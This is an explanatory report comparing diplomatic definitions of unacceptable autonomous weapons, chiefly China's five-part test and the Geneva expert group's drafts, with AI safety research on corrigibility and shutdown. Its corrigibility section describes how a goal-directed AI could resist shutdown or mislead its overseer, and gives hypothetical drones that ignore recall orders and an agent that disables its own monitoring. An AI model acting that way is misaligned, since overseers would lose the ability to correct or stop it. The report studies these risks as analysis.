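# Do diplomatic definitions of unacceptable weapon autonomy match AI safety concerns about corrigibility and shutdown?

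## What are states trying to define, and why compare it with research on AI shutdown?

A lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) is a weapon that can identify, select and engage targets without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a 1980 arms treaty, and some of them have tried to say which kinds of autonomy the law should forbid. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, have separately worked on how to build a capable system that lets people correct it and switch it off. Several of the diplomats' criteria seem to address a similar concern, especially the test of whether anyone can stop a weapon once it has started.

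### What counts as an autonomous weapon

*Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), a briefing by Stop Killer Robots, a civil society coalition that campaigns for a treaty, defines autonomous weapons by a gap in time. A person activates the weapon, and it later applies force to something its sensors have picked out, with no further command.

The Israeli Harpy, an old example, is a loitering munition, a drone with a built-in warhead that circles over an area until a target turns up. From the early 1990s it could find, attack and destroy enemy radar transmitters, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. People choose the area and the kind of target, but not the particular radar. None of this requires artificial intelligence, as UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, points out in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. It counts even landmines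 among the weapons with rudimentary autonomous functions, since a mine acts on its trigger once someone has armed it.

Government experts meeting in Geneva have drafted a wording that would cover the Harpy. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025, describes a LAWS as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those steps. A weapon still fits this description if a person set the target's parameters beforehand, or if someone uses it only to injure or to wreck equipment. The inclusion of injury bears on a long dispute over the word "lethal". The United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), the Secretary-General's summary of governments' views, records that several states had argued that lethality depends on how people use a weapon.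 Several also wanted to exclude certain anti-aircraft and missile defences, arguing that these are defensive, run on deterministic algorithms and have caused no legal controversy in decades of use.

### Approving, vetoing and launching

Degrees of weapon autonomy are usually defined by what a person still has to do. With a human "in the loop", the weapon engages only targets an operator has selected. With a human "on the loop", the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while an operator watches and can halt it. With a human "out of the loop", the operator launches the weapon and takes no further part. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, matches these labels to the semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous systems in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

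A weapon labelled semi-autonomous may still be impossible to stop after launch. A "fire and forget" missile has this label because a human identified its target, but the operator may have no way to call it back. At the more autonomous end of the scale, *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a strike about two years earlier near the Ukrainian town of Bakhmut, in which ten drones came down on a field and killed at least two soldiers. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets, and he said of the human role, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead".

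The same weapon can also fall at several points on the scale. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but Just Security notes that Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must approve each engagement. The drone could operate without that approval, but the people who field it have chosen to require it. An operator can veto an attack only if the communications link works. Russia's V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence has called autonomous, can operate where radio control is unavailable, and an operator with formal authority to halt a weapon cannot do so if the weapon cannot receive the order.

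This leaves a choice between defining the machine's capacity and defining the way people use it. The US directive counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported. The Geneva draft seems to do the same, because it refers to what a system "can" do. On a plain reading, a supervised weapon is a LAWS even while its supervisor is watching, and an Altius whose operator approves every shot may be one too. On the related question of the human role, several governments told the Secretary-General that nominal human input, meaning input that makes no material difference to how the weapon selects or engages targets, is not enough.

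### The treaty, the experts and the rule of consensus

States discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its full title mentions weapons that injure excessively or have indiscriminate effects, but not loss of control over a machine. UNODA describes the treaty as a framework convention with five protocols, which contain the bans and restrictions on undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. Any party may propose another protocol, and supporters of a binding agreement on LAWS hope to get one this way. They have a precedent for acting early, since the parties banned blinding lasers in 1995, before anyone had used them.

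The treaty's protocol on mines contains an early version of the rule about stopping. It bars states from using mines that cannot destroy or deactivate themselves, except in fenced, monitored and marked areas. Such mines cannot resist deactivation, but they are a problem because they keep working after the people who laid them have left.

The parties agreed in 2013 to take up LAWS. They held informal meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016, then created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in 2017. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists the mandates and reports in order. From 2024 the group's task was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Governments were to agree on what a text might contain while leaving open whether it would be binding. The group's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in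 den Bosch, organized the work around a rolling text, a draft revised in successive versions. The GGE adopted its final set of elements on 4 September 2026.

Consensus means that no party objects, so any one of the CCW's 128 parties can block a decision. In 2021 the GGE could not even agree on how to report its own deliberations. At the Review Conference in November 2026, opposition from the United States, Russia and others kept the parties from opening treaty negotiations, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

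The rule affects wording as much as outcomes, which matters to anyone reading a GGE text as a technical definition. In den Bosch told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that the result was not the preferred outcome of any single delegation. Austria's delegate was blunter, complaining of deleted paragraphs and of changes, some of them fundamental, that a few delegations had introduced at the last minute, according to the meeting's automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Vagueness can also be deliberate. The US directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and a 2018 US white paper explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term with no fixed level. A negotiator may need a phrase that governments can sign while they still disagree about which systems it covers, whereas a researcher generally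 wants a definition that settles that question for any given system.

Many proposals would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, which is known as a two-tier approach. UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended a two-tier treaty in 2023. It would ban LAWS that function without human control or oversight and that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict. It would regulate all other autonomous weapons. The GGE's December 2025 draft has a similar structure. Its prohibitions cover, for instance, the use of LAWS whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. Its measures for weapons that remain lawful include limits on how long and over what area they operate, and a means of deactivating them in time.

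The tier a property falls in matters a good deal when comparing definitions. China's five-part definition lists the impossibility of termination as one feature of a weapon to prohibit. In the 2025 draft, timely deactivation is one of several measures that states "should" use to secure human control, and they could instead use a mechanism that makes the weapon destroy or neutralise itself.

### The law behind the criteria

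Three rules of international humanitarian law recur throughout the diplomatic texts. Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precautions require those who plan and carry out an attack to take feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call the attack off if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

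The delay between activation and the use of force complicates all three. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation most closely associated with this body of law, gives the example of a civilian bus in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The bus is a lawful target while soldiers travel in it, but it goes back to carrying civilians before the strike arrives. A pilot might notice the change, but a weapon that matches shapes to a stored target profile might not, and the person who launched it may no longer be watching. In an older briefing, *Autonomous weapon systems*, the ICRC asked whether such a weapon could cancel an attack that risked disproportionate effects on civilians. Commanders have a duty to call off some attacks, and they can hardly do so if the weapon gives them no way to stop it. This is a good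 legal reason to care about stopping a weapon, even if the weapon would never resist.

In its 2025 draft, the GGE wrote that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to conflict and individuals, "not on machines", and that people cannot transfer their responsibility to machines. A diplomatic requirement that a weapon be stoppable is thus a requirement that people, including the commander, keep the means of stopping it. How the weapon's software is disposed to behave matters only insofar as it affects what those people can do.

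### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

AI safety researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown by its authorised overseers and does not work against them. A capable system might lack this property even without malice or a survival instinct. Suppose engineers build a system that chooses whichever plan best achieves a goal, such as keeping a hospital supplied with power. Plans in which somebody switches the system off halfway will mostly score worse than plans in which it keeps running. If the system can foresee the shutdown, and can block it or mislead the person who controls the switch, the planning ability that makes it useful will tend to favour doing so. Rewarding the system for shutting down can also fail, because it may then gain by provoking its own shutdown. The shutdown problem is how to design a capable goal-directed system that shuts down when told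 to, neither prevents nor seeks shutdown, and is otherwise useful. Researchers have formalised this problem mathematically in several ways, including the off-switch game, which models when a machine that is unsure of human preferences gains by leaving its off switch usable.

### What would it mean for the two to match?

Some of the states' requirements closely resemble correction and shutdown in AI research. When governments listed for the Secretary-General what human control over a weapon has to include, they named the ability to redefine or modify the system's objective and the ability to interrupt or deactivate it. The December 2025 draft also has a measure against weapons that significantly modify their own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during a mission. This problem is similar to the researchers' concern about systems whose goals drift.

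But diplomats and arms-control lawyers wrote these phrases for weapons, with IHL in mind. The GGE's mandate called for technological expertise alongside legal and military expertise, so they were not ignorant of the technology. Their question was whether a commander can call off a strike, which depends on things like radio links, fuzes and the time left before impact. Researchers who study AI shutdown also have to ask whether a goal-directed system will comply when it is called off, and that depends on what its planning favours.

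One could object that the comparison is pointless because the weapons in question are not planners of that kind. A Harpy has no representation of its own off switch. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* covers a 2026 dispute over military use of the AI company Anthropic's models. It notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) in an autonomous weapon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the Pentagon unrestricted access partly because such models were not yet reliable enough for use in these weapons.

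The objection is fair for most weapons that armies field now, but weaker for those they may field while a treaty is in force. The company Scale AI already promotes "agentic warfare", in which AI systems would plan, test and carry out actions in several steps, and the White House has ordered the Pentagon to speed up its use of AI in warfighting. In den Bosch said that the GGE's description of LAWS was meant to withstand the test of time, so it is reasonable to ask how it would apply to a weapon that plans.

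Whether the definitions match the safety concerns depends on what "match" means. In the weakest sense, it means that diplomats and AI researchers use the same words. This is little evidence that they share a concern, because both can say "terminate" and mean different things, such as aborting one engagement, destroying a drone in flight or ending a computer process.

In a stronger sense, the definitions match if a diplomat and an AI safety researcher would reject the same systems. A landmine with no self-destruct mechanism fails a test of whether anyone can stop it remotely, but it poses no shutdown problem, because it pursues no goal. A software agent that disables its own monitoring would alarm the researcher, but the CCW does not cover it because it is not a weapon.

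In the most demanding sense, the definitions match only if they prevent the same failure, so that a state which obeyed the diplomatic rule would also have dealt with what researchers fear. Ruling out the same systems does not guarantee this. Suppose a diplomat and a researcher both reject the same drone, the diplomat because jamming cuts its radio link and the researcher because its planning favours ignoring a recall order whenever a target is near. If the manufacturer fits a better radio, the diplomat's objection is resolved, but the drone is still likely to ignore a recall order when it is near a target.

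## Which weapons would China's five-part definition prohibit?

An AI safety researcher would recognise two of the five features in China's definition of an unacceptable autonomous weapon: nobody can stop it, and it learns more than people expected. But the ban China has proposed would cover only weapons that also have the other three features, and each of those excludes some weapons.

### Five characteristics and two classes

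In China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), a proposal to the GGE, the government asked states to prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. It gave an unacceptable weapon five basic characteristics:

- Lethality: the weapon has a sufficient lethal payload, and the means to use it.
- Autonomy: no human intervenes in or controls the weapon "during the entire process of executing a task".
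- Impossibility of termination (the termination criterion): once the weapon has started, there is "no way to terminate the operation".
- Indiscriminate killing: the weapon kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
- Evolution (the evolution criterion): the weapon learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its functions and capabilities further than humans expected.

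China says an acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous but is "always under human control". By this it means that people can use the weapon in a reliable and manageable way and suspend it at any time, and that the weapon complies with the basic principles of IHL. Each government would choose its own measures for regulating these weapons.

Some weapons fit neither description. For example, a drone that accepts a recall order only during its first ten minutes is not impossible to terminate, but nobody can suspend it "at any time" either.

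The five characteristics come from a position paper that China gave the GGE in April 2018. The wording has hardly changed since. *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023) quotes the earlier version, which has "indiscriminate effects" instead of "indiscriminate killing" and refers to terminating "the device" instead of "the operation". China's use of the list has changed more. In 2018 China used the five to characterise LAWS in general, so a weapon that lacked one of them was not a LAWS. In 2022 it used them only for the unacceptable class and left the definition of LAWS open. This is an improvement, because a weapon outside the ban can now be regulated.

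Other delegations also considered machines that learn. A United Nations summary of the April 2018 talks records a discussion of "self-learning and self-evolution", which could allow a machine to redefine its targets. China's evolution criterion is broader because it covers any unexpected growth in what the weapon can do.

China's support for a ban has varied. In 2016 it called for a binding protocol like the one on blinding lasers, but it left that call out of its April 2018 paper (Kania, 2018, *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*). A few days later, its delegation announced that it wanted to negotiate a ban. When campaigners asked about the ban's scope, the delegation said it would cover the use of fully autonomous weapons but not their development or production (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2018). China's 2022 paper again uses the blinding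 laser protocol as a model, but doesn't specify whether states could still develop the prohibited weapons.

### Does a weapon need all five?

Commentators generally assume that a weapon must meet all five criteria to be prohibited. In *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), an article for the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war institute, Gerald Mako describes the criteria as cumulative and calls the resulting line "remarkably narrow".

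China wrote that the basic characteristics "should include but not limited to" the five, which sounds like an open list. Even so, having just one of them cannot be enough to prohibit a weapon, because lethality is on the list, and China noted in the same paper that the CCW is not intended to prohibit all conventional weapons.

The next paragraph of the paper is clearer. In it, China proposed a legal instrument against weapons "with all of the five characteristics", which "clearly have anti-human characteristics". Having all five is therefore enough for prohibition. China did not say outright that having four is not enough, and a delegate who wanted a wider ban could argue from the open wording that some weapons with four also belong in the unacceptable class. But the open wording could also make the ban narrower. If a weapon must have every characteristic on the list, adding a sixth would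 add another condition for prohibition.

China's offer is best read as a ban on only those weapons that have all five characteristics. This leaves open whether a weapon with only four of them is acceptable.

### How another condition can shrink a ban or widen it

Write L, A, T, I and E for the sets of weapons that have each of the five characteristics. On the cumulative reading, the prohibited weapons are those in all five sets at once:

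prohibited = L ∩ A ∩ T ∩ I ∩ E

Adding a sixth condition could shrink the set of weapons that meet every condition or leave it unchanged, but could never enlarge it. This is easy to miss because a longer list of alarming features looks like a stricter rule.

A lethal weapon either has or lacks each of the other four characteristics, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. The ban covers only one of them. China's acceptable class requires human control, the ability to suspend the weapon and compliance with IHL, so it excludes any weapon with autonomy (in China's sense), impossibility of termination or indiscriminate killing. The description of that class does not mention learning, so at most two combinations qualify, one with evolution and one without. At least thirteen combinations therefore fall into neither class, though some may never occur in practice and the count does not measure how many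 weapons are affected. A fire-and-forget missile, if it counts as an autonomous weapon at all, falls outside the ban because a human chooses its target, and outside the acceptable class because it cannot be called back.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which states negotiated outside the CCW in 2008, uses the same kind of list to exempt weapons rather than prohibit them. A cluster munition scatters smaller explosives called submunitions, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians long afterwards. In the treaty text published by the United Nations, one exemption from the definition covers a munition that "has all of the following characteristics": it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions, and each of these weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target object, and has both an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating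 feature.

Here the cumulative conditions describe what is exempt:

prohibited = cluster munitions − (C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ C₃ ∩ C₄ ∩ C₅)

China's definition would ban only weapons that have all five bad features, so a manufacturer could escape the ban by leaving out any one of them, presumably whichever is cheapest or most useful to omit. The cluster munitions treaty uses its five conditions to define an exemption instead. A manufacturer must include every safeguard on the list, so a weapon with four of them but no self-deactivation does not qualify. Adding a sixth condition to the treaty's list would shrink the exemption and so widen the ban.

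The description of acceptable weapons in China's own paper is a list that could work like the exemption for cluster munitions. If states prohibited every lethal autonomous weapon that did not meet that description, the ban would cover at least fourteen of the sixteen combinations instead of one. Adding a requirement to the list, such as a bar on learning during a mission, would then make the ban stricter.

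China did not propose this in 2022, but it had come closer in 2021. According to Bode and colleagues, it spoke in favour that year of a worldwide pledge by states not to build fully autonomous weapons that choose and attack targets with no possibility of "human suspension at any time". That wording would cover such weapons whether or not they also learned or killed indiscriminately.

### Three weapons, five tests

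This section applies the definition to three weapons: an anti-personnel mine with no self-destruct mechanism, a loitering munition whose operator can abort the attack by radio, and a swarm of drones that learns in flight and has no radio link, but attacks only what its software classifies as a military vehicle. The mine is a familiar type, and the other two are simplified examples.

| Characteristic | Anti-personnel mine | Loitering munition with abort link | Learning swarm with no link |
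|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | Yes, once armed | Arguable | Yes |
| Impossibility of termination | Yes, at least remotely | No, while the link works | Yes |
| Indiscriminate killing | Yes | No | No |
| Evolution | No | No | Yes |
| Has all five? | No | No | No |
| Fits China's acceptable class? | No | Perhaps | No |

A landmine comes close to being prohibited. Nobody intervenes after a soldier arms it, and it explodes under a child as readily as under a combatant. A deminer can still disable it by hand, so whether it is impossible to terminate depends on how literally one reads the definition's phrase "no way". But a mine learns nothing, so it fails the evolution criterion and the five-part ban does not cover it. Other treaty rules already restrict mines, so this gap may not matter much, but it shows that the evolution criterion can exempt a very crude weapon.

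The loitering munition lacks at least three of the five characteristics. Its autonomy is arguable because China's definition requires the absence of human "intervention and control" throughout the task. If an operator's unused power to abort counts as control, the munition is not autonomous, and neither is any other weapon that somebody can stop. The requirement that termination be impossible would then add almost nothing, because every autonomous weapon would already meet it. If only actual intervention counts, the munition is autonomous whenever the operator only watches, and whether it can be terminated is a separate test.

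The abort link may also put the munition in the acceptable class, provided that the munition complies with international humanitarian law. Jamming the link could remove it from that class, because the operator could no longer suspend it at any time. The jammed munition would still not be prohibited, because it does not learn or kill indiscriminately.

Of these weapons, the swarm should worry an AI safety researcher most. It acts without human intervention, changes in ways its designers did not foresee, and cannot receive an order to stop. The ban would not cover it because it filters its targets, even if it does so badly. Suppose it mistakes one civilian bus in five for an army truck. Using it near a busy road might well violate IHL, but China's definition covers only weapons that kill "regardless" of their targets, and the swarm would still be distinguishing between targets to some extent.

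The swarm might also come to meet the definition after launch. If it can expand its functions beyond human expectations, its designers can hardly guarantee that it will keep choosing targets as it did in testing. It might start to attack indiscriminately halfway through a mission, and would then have all five characteristics when nobody could stop it. An inspector who examined the swarm before launch could correctly have found that it was not prohibited.

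### The complaint that almost nothing qualifies

Bode and colleagues write that the definition is conceptually clear but sets "an extremely high threshold" for legal regulation. Because it focuses on full autonomy, it leaves out problematic weapons with less autonomy. They mention three Chinese loitering munitions, the CM-501, CH-901 and WS-43, which can reportedly fly autonomously and identify and locate targets. Nothing in that description suggests that these weapons learn beyond expectations or kill regardless of target.

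Kania had made a similar argument within days of the 2018 paper. The definition would exclude a system with a failsafe to shut it down after a malfunction, as well as a highly autonomous weapon with limited human involvement that could tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones. A ban on the few weapons it covers could be symbolic and could implicitly legitimise the rest. Kania also compared the definition with a 2011 dictionary of Chinese military terms, which describes an artificially intelligent weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. The dictionary entry does not require the weapon to be unstoppable or indiscriminate.

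A reader on an AI safety forum went further. Commenting on *China's position on autonomous weapons*, a post that excerpts academic work on the definition, the reader concluded that the law would apply to nothing anybody would try to build "short of prepotent superintelligence", meaning an AI too powerful for humanity to stop. The definition might not cover even that, because a superintelligent weapon would probably be very good at telling targets apart, and if it used that ability it would not be killing indiscriminately in China's sense. Another comment was about whether the evolution criterion is too vague for AI agents that have external memory or pick up a task from a few examples. China seems to have recognized some of this difficulty, since it invited "more specific evaluation criteria on autonomy and evolution" in its 2022 paper.

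The requirement that a weapon kill indiscriminately probably excludes the most weapons from the ban. An army has its own reason not to want a mobile weapon that kills regardless of target, since it would also kill the army's own soldiers. Armies have tolerated this in mines, which stay where they are placed, but they have much less reason to tolerate it in a drone swarm. A state that built a swarm would want a target filter whether or not a treaty required one. The filter would put the swarm outside the ban, which would then give the state no further reason to add a radio link or limit the swarm's learning.

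The Chinese delegates to the GGE interviewed for *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (Qiao-Franco and Bode, 2023) did not regard the definition as narrow. According to the excerpt in *China's position on autonomous weapons*, they thought that rapid technological progress could soon produce weapons with no human oversight, especially in advanced countries such as the United States.

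The delegates have a point about autonomy. Strikes like the one near Bakhmut suggest that weapons with little or no oversight after launch are no longer far off. A ban can also be worth having before anyone owns the weapon, as with blinding lasers. But their answer concerns only one of the five characteristics, or two if an absence of oversight also means that nobody can stop the weapon. A drone with no human oversight would still fall outside the definition if it recognises tanks or if its software stays fixed. The blinding laser protocol does not have this weakness. It bans lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, and a manufacturer cannot avoid the ban by adding an unrelated safeguard.

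It is harder to establish why China chose such a demanding definition. Bode and colleagues think China mainly fears that a more advanced rival, above all the United States, will exploit autonomous weapons, and sees a ban as a way to restrain that rival. They think it worries less about the more remote possibility of robots taking over. Kania suspected that ambiguity let China develop its own weapons while putting pressure on democracies, but also thought the Chinese military unlikely to release uncontrolled machines, because its command culture is built on centralised control. Qiao-Franco and Bode trace China's ambivalence to competing practices in its economy, science, defence and diplomacy. In *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026) found both Party-led human control and a strategic use of ambiguity in the domestic debate. These accounts are compatible,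 since a government could sincerely fear an unstoppable weapon and still make sure that a ban on it would not restrict its own programmes.

### What China has said in 2025 and 2026

China has not withdrawn the five characteristics, but several of its main recent statements omit them. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' April 2025 submission to the UN, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), calls for human control of weapon systems and tiered management according to risk. The ministry's October 2025 *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025) supports a binding instrument on LAWS "when the conditions are mature", after agreement on characterisation and scope. Neither document includes the five characteristics. China's *Working paper* (2025) of 27 November cites earlier Chinese position papers on military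 AI and AI ethics, but not the 2022 paper on LAWS.

In the March 2026 Lieber Institute article, Mako nevertheless wrote that China's contributions through the 2025 GGE sessions had left the cumulative threshold unchanged, and saw no reason to expect a marked change soon. Mako also noted that China abstained in November 2025 when 156 states backed a General Assembly draft resolution on autonomous weapons.

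The language China does repeat is closer to its description of acceptable weapons. Its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in June 2026 that all relevant weapon systems should remain under human control at all times, as reported in Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). Taken literally, this standard is far more demanding than the five-part ban, and the learning swarm would fail it. But it is a general principle from a speech, and China has not proposed to prohibit every weapon that fails it.

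When China returned to the question of scope at the GGE's final session, its delegate asked for a definition neither so narrow that it left loopholes nor so broad that it held back future technology, according to the automatic transcript for 31 August in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). China wanted to exclude long-existing weapons that international law already regulates, and to specify that LAWS are designed to kill people and capable of doing so. The delegate did not mention termination or evolution while discussing the draft description of LAWS.

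China also asked the group to delete a sentence under which a weapon can still be a LAWS even if a human designed it, programmed it or determined its set of potential targets. China found the sentence vague and worried that it might cover missiles. Without it, a government could argue that programming a target profile before launch is human intervention, so a drone that searches a wide area for any tank is not a LAWS. That would bring back much of the difficulty with "the entire process" in China's own definition of autonomy. The Chair cautioned strongly against removing parts of the text and was hesitant about the words "designed to".

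## What have other states and the Geneva talks defined as unacceptable?

The main alternatives to China's definition would ban a weapon because of its effects, because it targets people, or because no responsible human commands it. None would ban a weapon simply because nobody can stop it or because it learns. The GGE's drafts contain rules on stopping a weapon and on self-modification, but these are precautions for weapons that remain lawful.

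### Where France, the United States, Russia and the ICRC draw the line

France and several European partners have proposed prohibiting lethal weapons that operate entirely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulating the rest. Their test is whether a commander decides on the weapon's use, sets its limits and answers for the result. The commander does not necessarily need to be able to stop the weapon. According to the United Nations automatic transcript of the morning session on 1 September 2026, France's delegate told the GGE that control can take many forms, some of them during development, and that not every measure for exercising it is necessary in every case. A drone that nobody can recall could therefore meet this test if a commander had restricted its targets and area tightly enough beforehand.

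The United States argues that any use of LAWS is an attack under IHL, so the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions already apply. It sees control and human judgement as ways of following those rules, not as separate legal standards. According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon's session, the US delegate said the rules always require a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and measures that limit civilian harm. The delegate did not include intervening in a weapon's operation, because the United States considers it unfeasible at times. The United States does not reject all prohibitions, and two days later it accepted the draft's two-tier structure while asking for corrections to how the draft stated the law.

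Russia sees no convincing arguments for any additional restrictions or prohibitions. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that LAWS have advantages from the standpoint of IHL, and that human control is important but each state should choose its own forms of it. Yet on 3 September Russia asked the GGE to add to the draft a passage from the group's 2019 report that includes a risk an AI safety researcher would recognise, the "risk of loss of control of the system". The passage lists this among the risks to consider when designing and deploying LAWS, and a government can easily acknowledge a risk that it only has to consider.

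The ICRC's proposal is the widest of the four. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those that target people, and restrict the others. The first ban overlaps with China's evolution criterion, since a weapon that learns in the field may become unpredictable. But a weapon with fixed software can be unpredictable too, for example in surroundings where its designers never tested it. The second ban would apply however well people controlled the weapon, even if they could stop it at any moment.

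The ICRC told the GGE that people have to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack. It does not claim that IHL always requires direct control over the weapon itself. In its view, states should ensure control over effects by ruling out the systems that are hardest to control, then applying a minimum set of measures to all others.

| | What it would prohibit | Ability to stop the weapon | Limits on self-modification |
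|---|---|---|---|
| China (2022) | Weapons with all five characteristics | Its absence is one condition of the ban | Unexpected learning is one condition of the ban |
| France and partners | Weapons outside human control and a responsible chain of command | A possible control measure | A possible control measure |
| United States | What existing IHL forbids | A measure to take where feasible | Objected to the GGE's draft measure |
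| Russia | Nothing new | Accepted as an example of a measure | Accepted as an example, with changes |
| ICRC | Unpredictable weapons and those that target people | Required for all LAWS | Required for all LAWS |

### Prohibitions and measures in the December 2025 draft

In den Bosch, the GGE's Chair, had to turn these positions into one text. In a speech published as the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, he called this rolling text his "best guess" at what the group might agree on. The December 2025 version has five parts, called boxes. Box III contains both the prohibitions and the measures for human control, so it shows how the drafters separated the two.

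The first prohibition in the GGE on LAWS draft applies "in all circumstances". It bars the use of LAWS that by their nature cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, that are inherently indiscriminate, or that otherwise cannot comply with IHL.

The second prohibition bars the use of LAWS if their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. A swarm that hunts armoured vehicles might pass this test in an empty desert and fail it in a town. The third prohibits attacks on civilians and civilian objects. Under a fourth provision, states would refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that cannot be used in compliance with IHL, except for small numbers kept for training and developing countermeasures.

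Most of this restates existing law, which already bans inherently indiscriminate weapons, whether or not they are autonomous. The second prohibition is the most useful for comparison with AI safety because it covers what people can foresee as well as what the weapon does. The learning swarm that falls outside China's ban because it filters its targets could fall under this prohibition if it were used near a busy road and the people who launched it could not anticipate what it would attack.

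The same rule could prohibit a weapon that nobody can stop, but only because of the weapon's effects. It would allow a weapon that can't be recalled if a short battery life and a narrow set of targets kept those effects within lawful bounds. It could also prohibit a weapon with an excellent recall system if the operators had no idea beforehand what it would hit.

The draft deals with stopping and self-modification separately, in a list of five measures through which states "should" ensure human judgement and control:

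- Operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations.
- Make sure that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- Ensure that the weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning.
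- Ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner, "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- Confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

Under this draft, a state that fielded a drone it could not recall, or a drone that rewrites its own mission, would depart from a recommended measure but would not be using a prohibited weapon.

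Two other sentences in the draft make the measures somewhat stronger than "should" implies. One describes context-appropriate human judgement and control as "needed" to ensure compliance with international law. The other requires states to take the prohibitions, requirements and measures "into account" when they design, develop and use LAWS. But a government could take deactivation into account and still decide against it, for instance because an enemy might imitate the deactivation signal.

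### What a system "is capable of"

These rules apply only to weapons that count as LAWS, so their reach depends on how LAWS are described. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by Aurel Sari on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, quotes the description in paragraph 25 of the adopted report. That description covers weapons and technological components "operating together" if the combination can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without a human operator intervening.

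The December draft did not include the words about loss of life. China, Israel and Greece had wanted the description to refer to lethality, while Norway, Belgium, Canada and Denmark worried that this would exclude weapons that only injure people or damage equipment. The compromise is based on whether the system can kill, so a drone that can kill people is still a LAWS when an army uses it against an empty radar station.

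The delegates also disagreed about whether to describe components that operate together "to" identify, select and engage a target, or components that "can" do so. Israel and Greece preferred "to", which would link the description to the components' purpose. The United Kingdom, Germany, Norway and others wanted "can". Shortly before the group adopted the report, den Bosch stated for the record that the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, he said that neither a system's intended purpose nor its primary function matters, and that the group had considered proposals of that kind but had not adopted them. On this understanding, a manufacturer cannot exclude a weapon from the category by calling it defensive.

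In a working paper for the final session, the ICRC (2026) had said that governments must not narrow the description in the draft of paragraph 25, which it called the foundation for all the provisions after it.

Paragraph 25 does exclude some systems, depending on how people choose the targets. A system is not a LAWS if the people planning or carrying out the attack determined the specific target or specific group of targets, but it remains one if a human only determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics. Norway gave the examples of an enemy vehicle with a known licence plate and a particular convoy of tanks moving down a particular road, either of which would be specific enough. Three enemy combatants in different parts of the battlefield would not form a specific group, even if the operator had chosen each of them. In den Bosch confirmed that the exclusion does not cover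 a system that decides what to attack within a whole category of targets.

Brazil feared that states would use the exclusion for weapons whose operators know the target but not the circumstances in which the weapon will strike it. It wanted humans to determine those circumstances too. Singapore replied that nobody can determine sudden changes in the weather or an enemy's reactions, and suggested that planners take only the anticipated circumstances into account. Brazil said this would defeat the purpose of its proposal.

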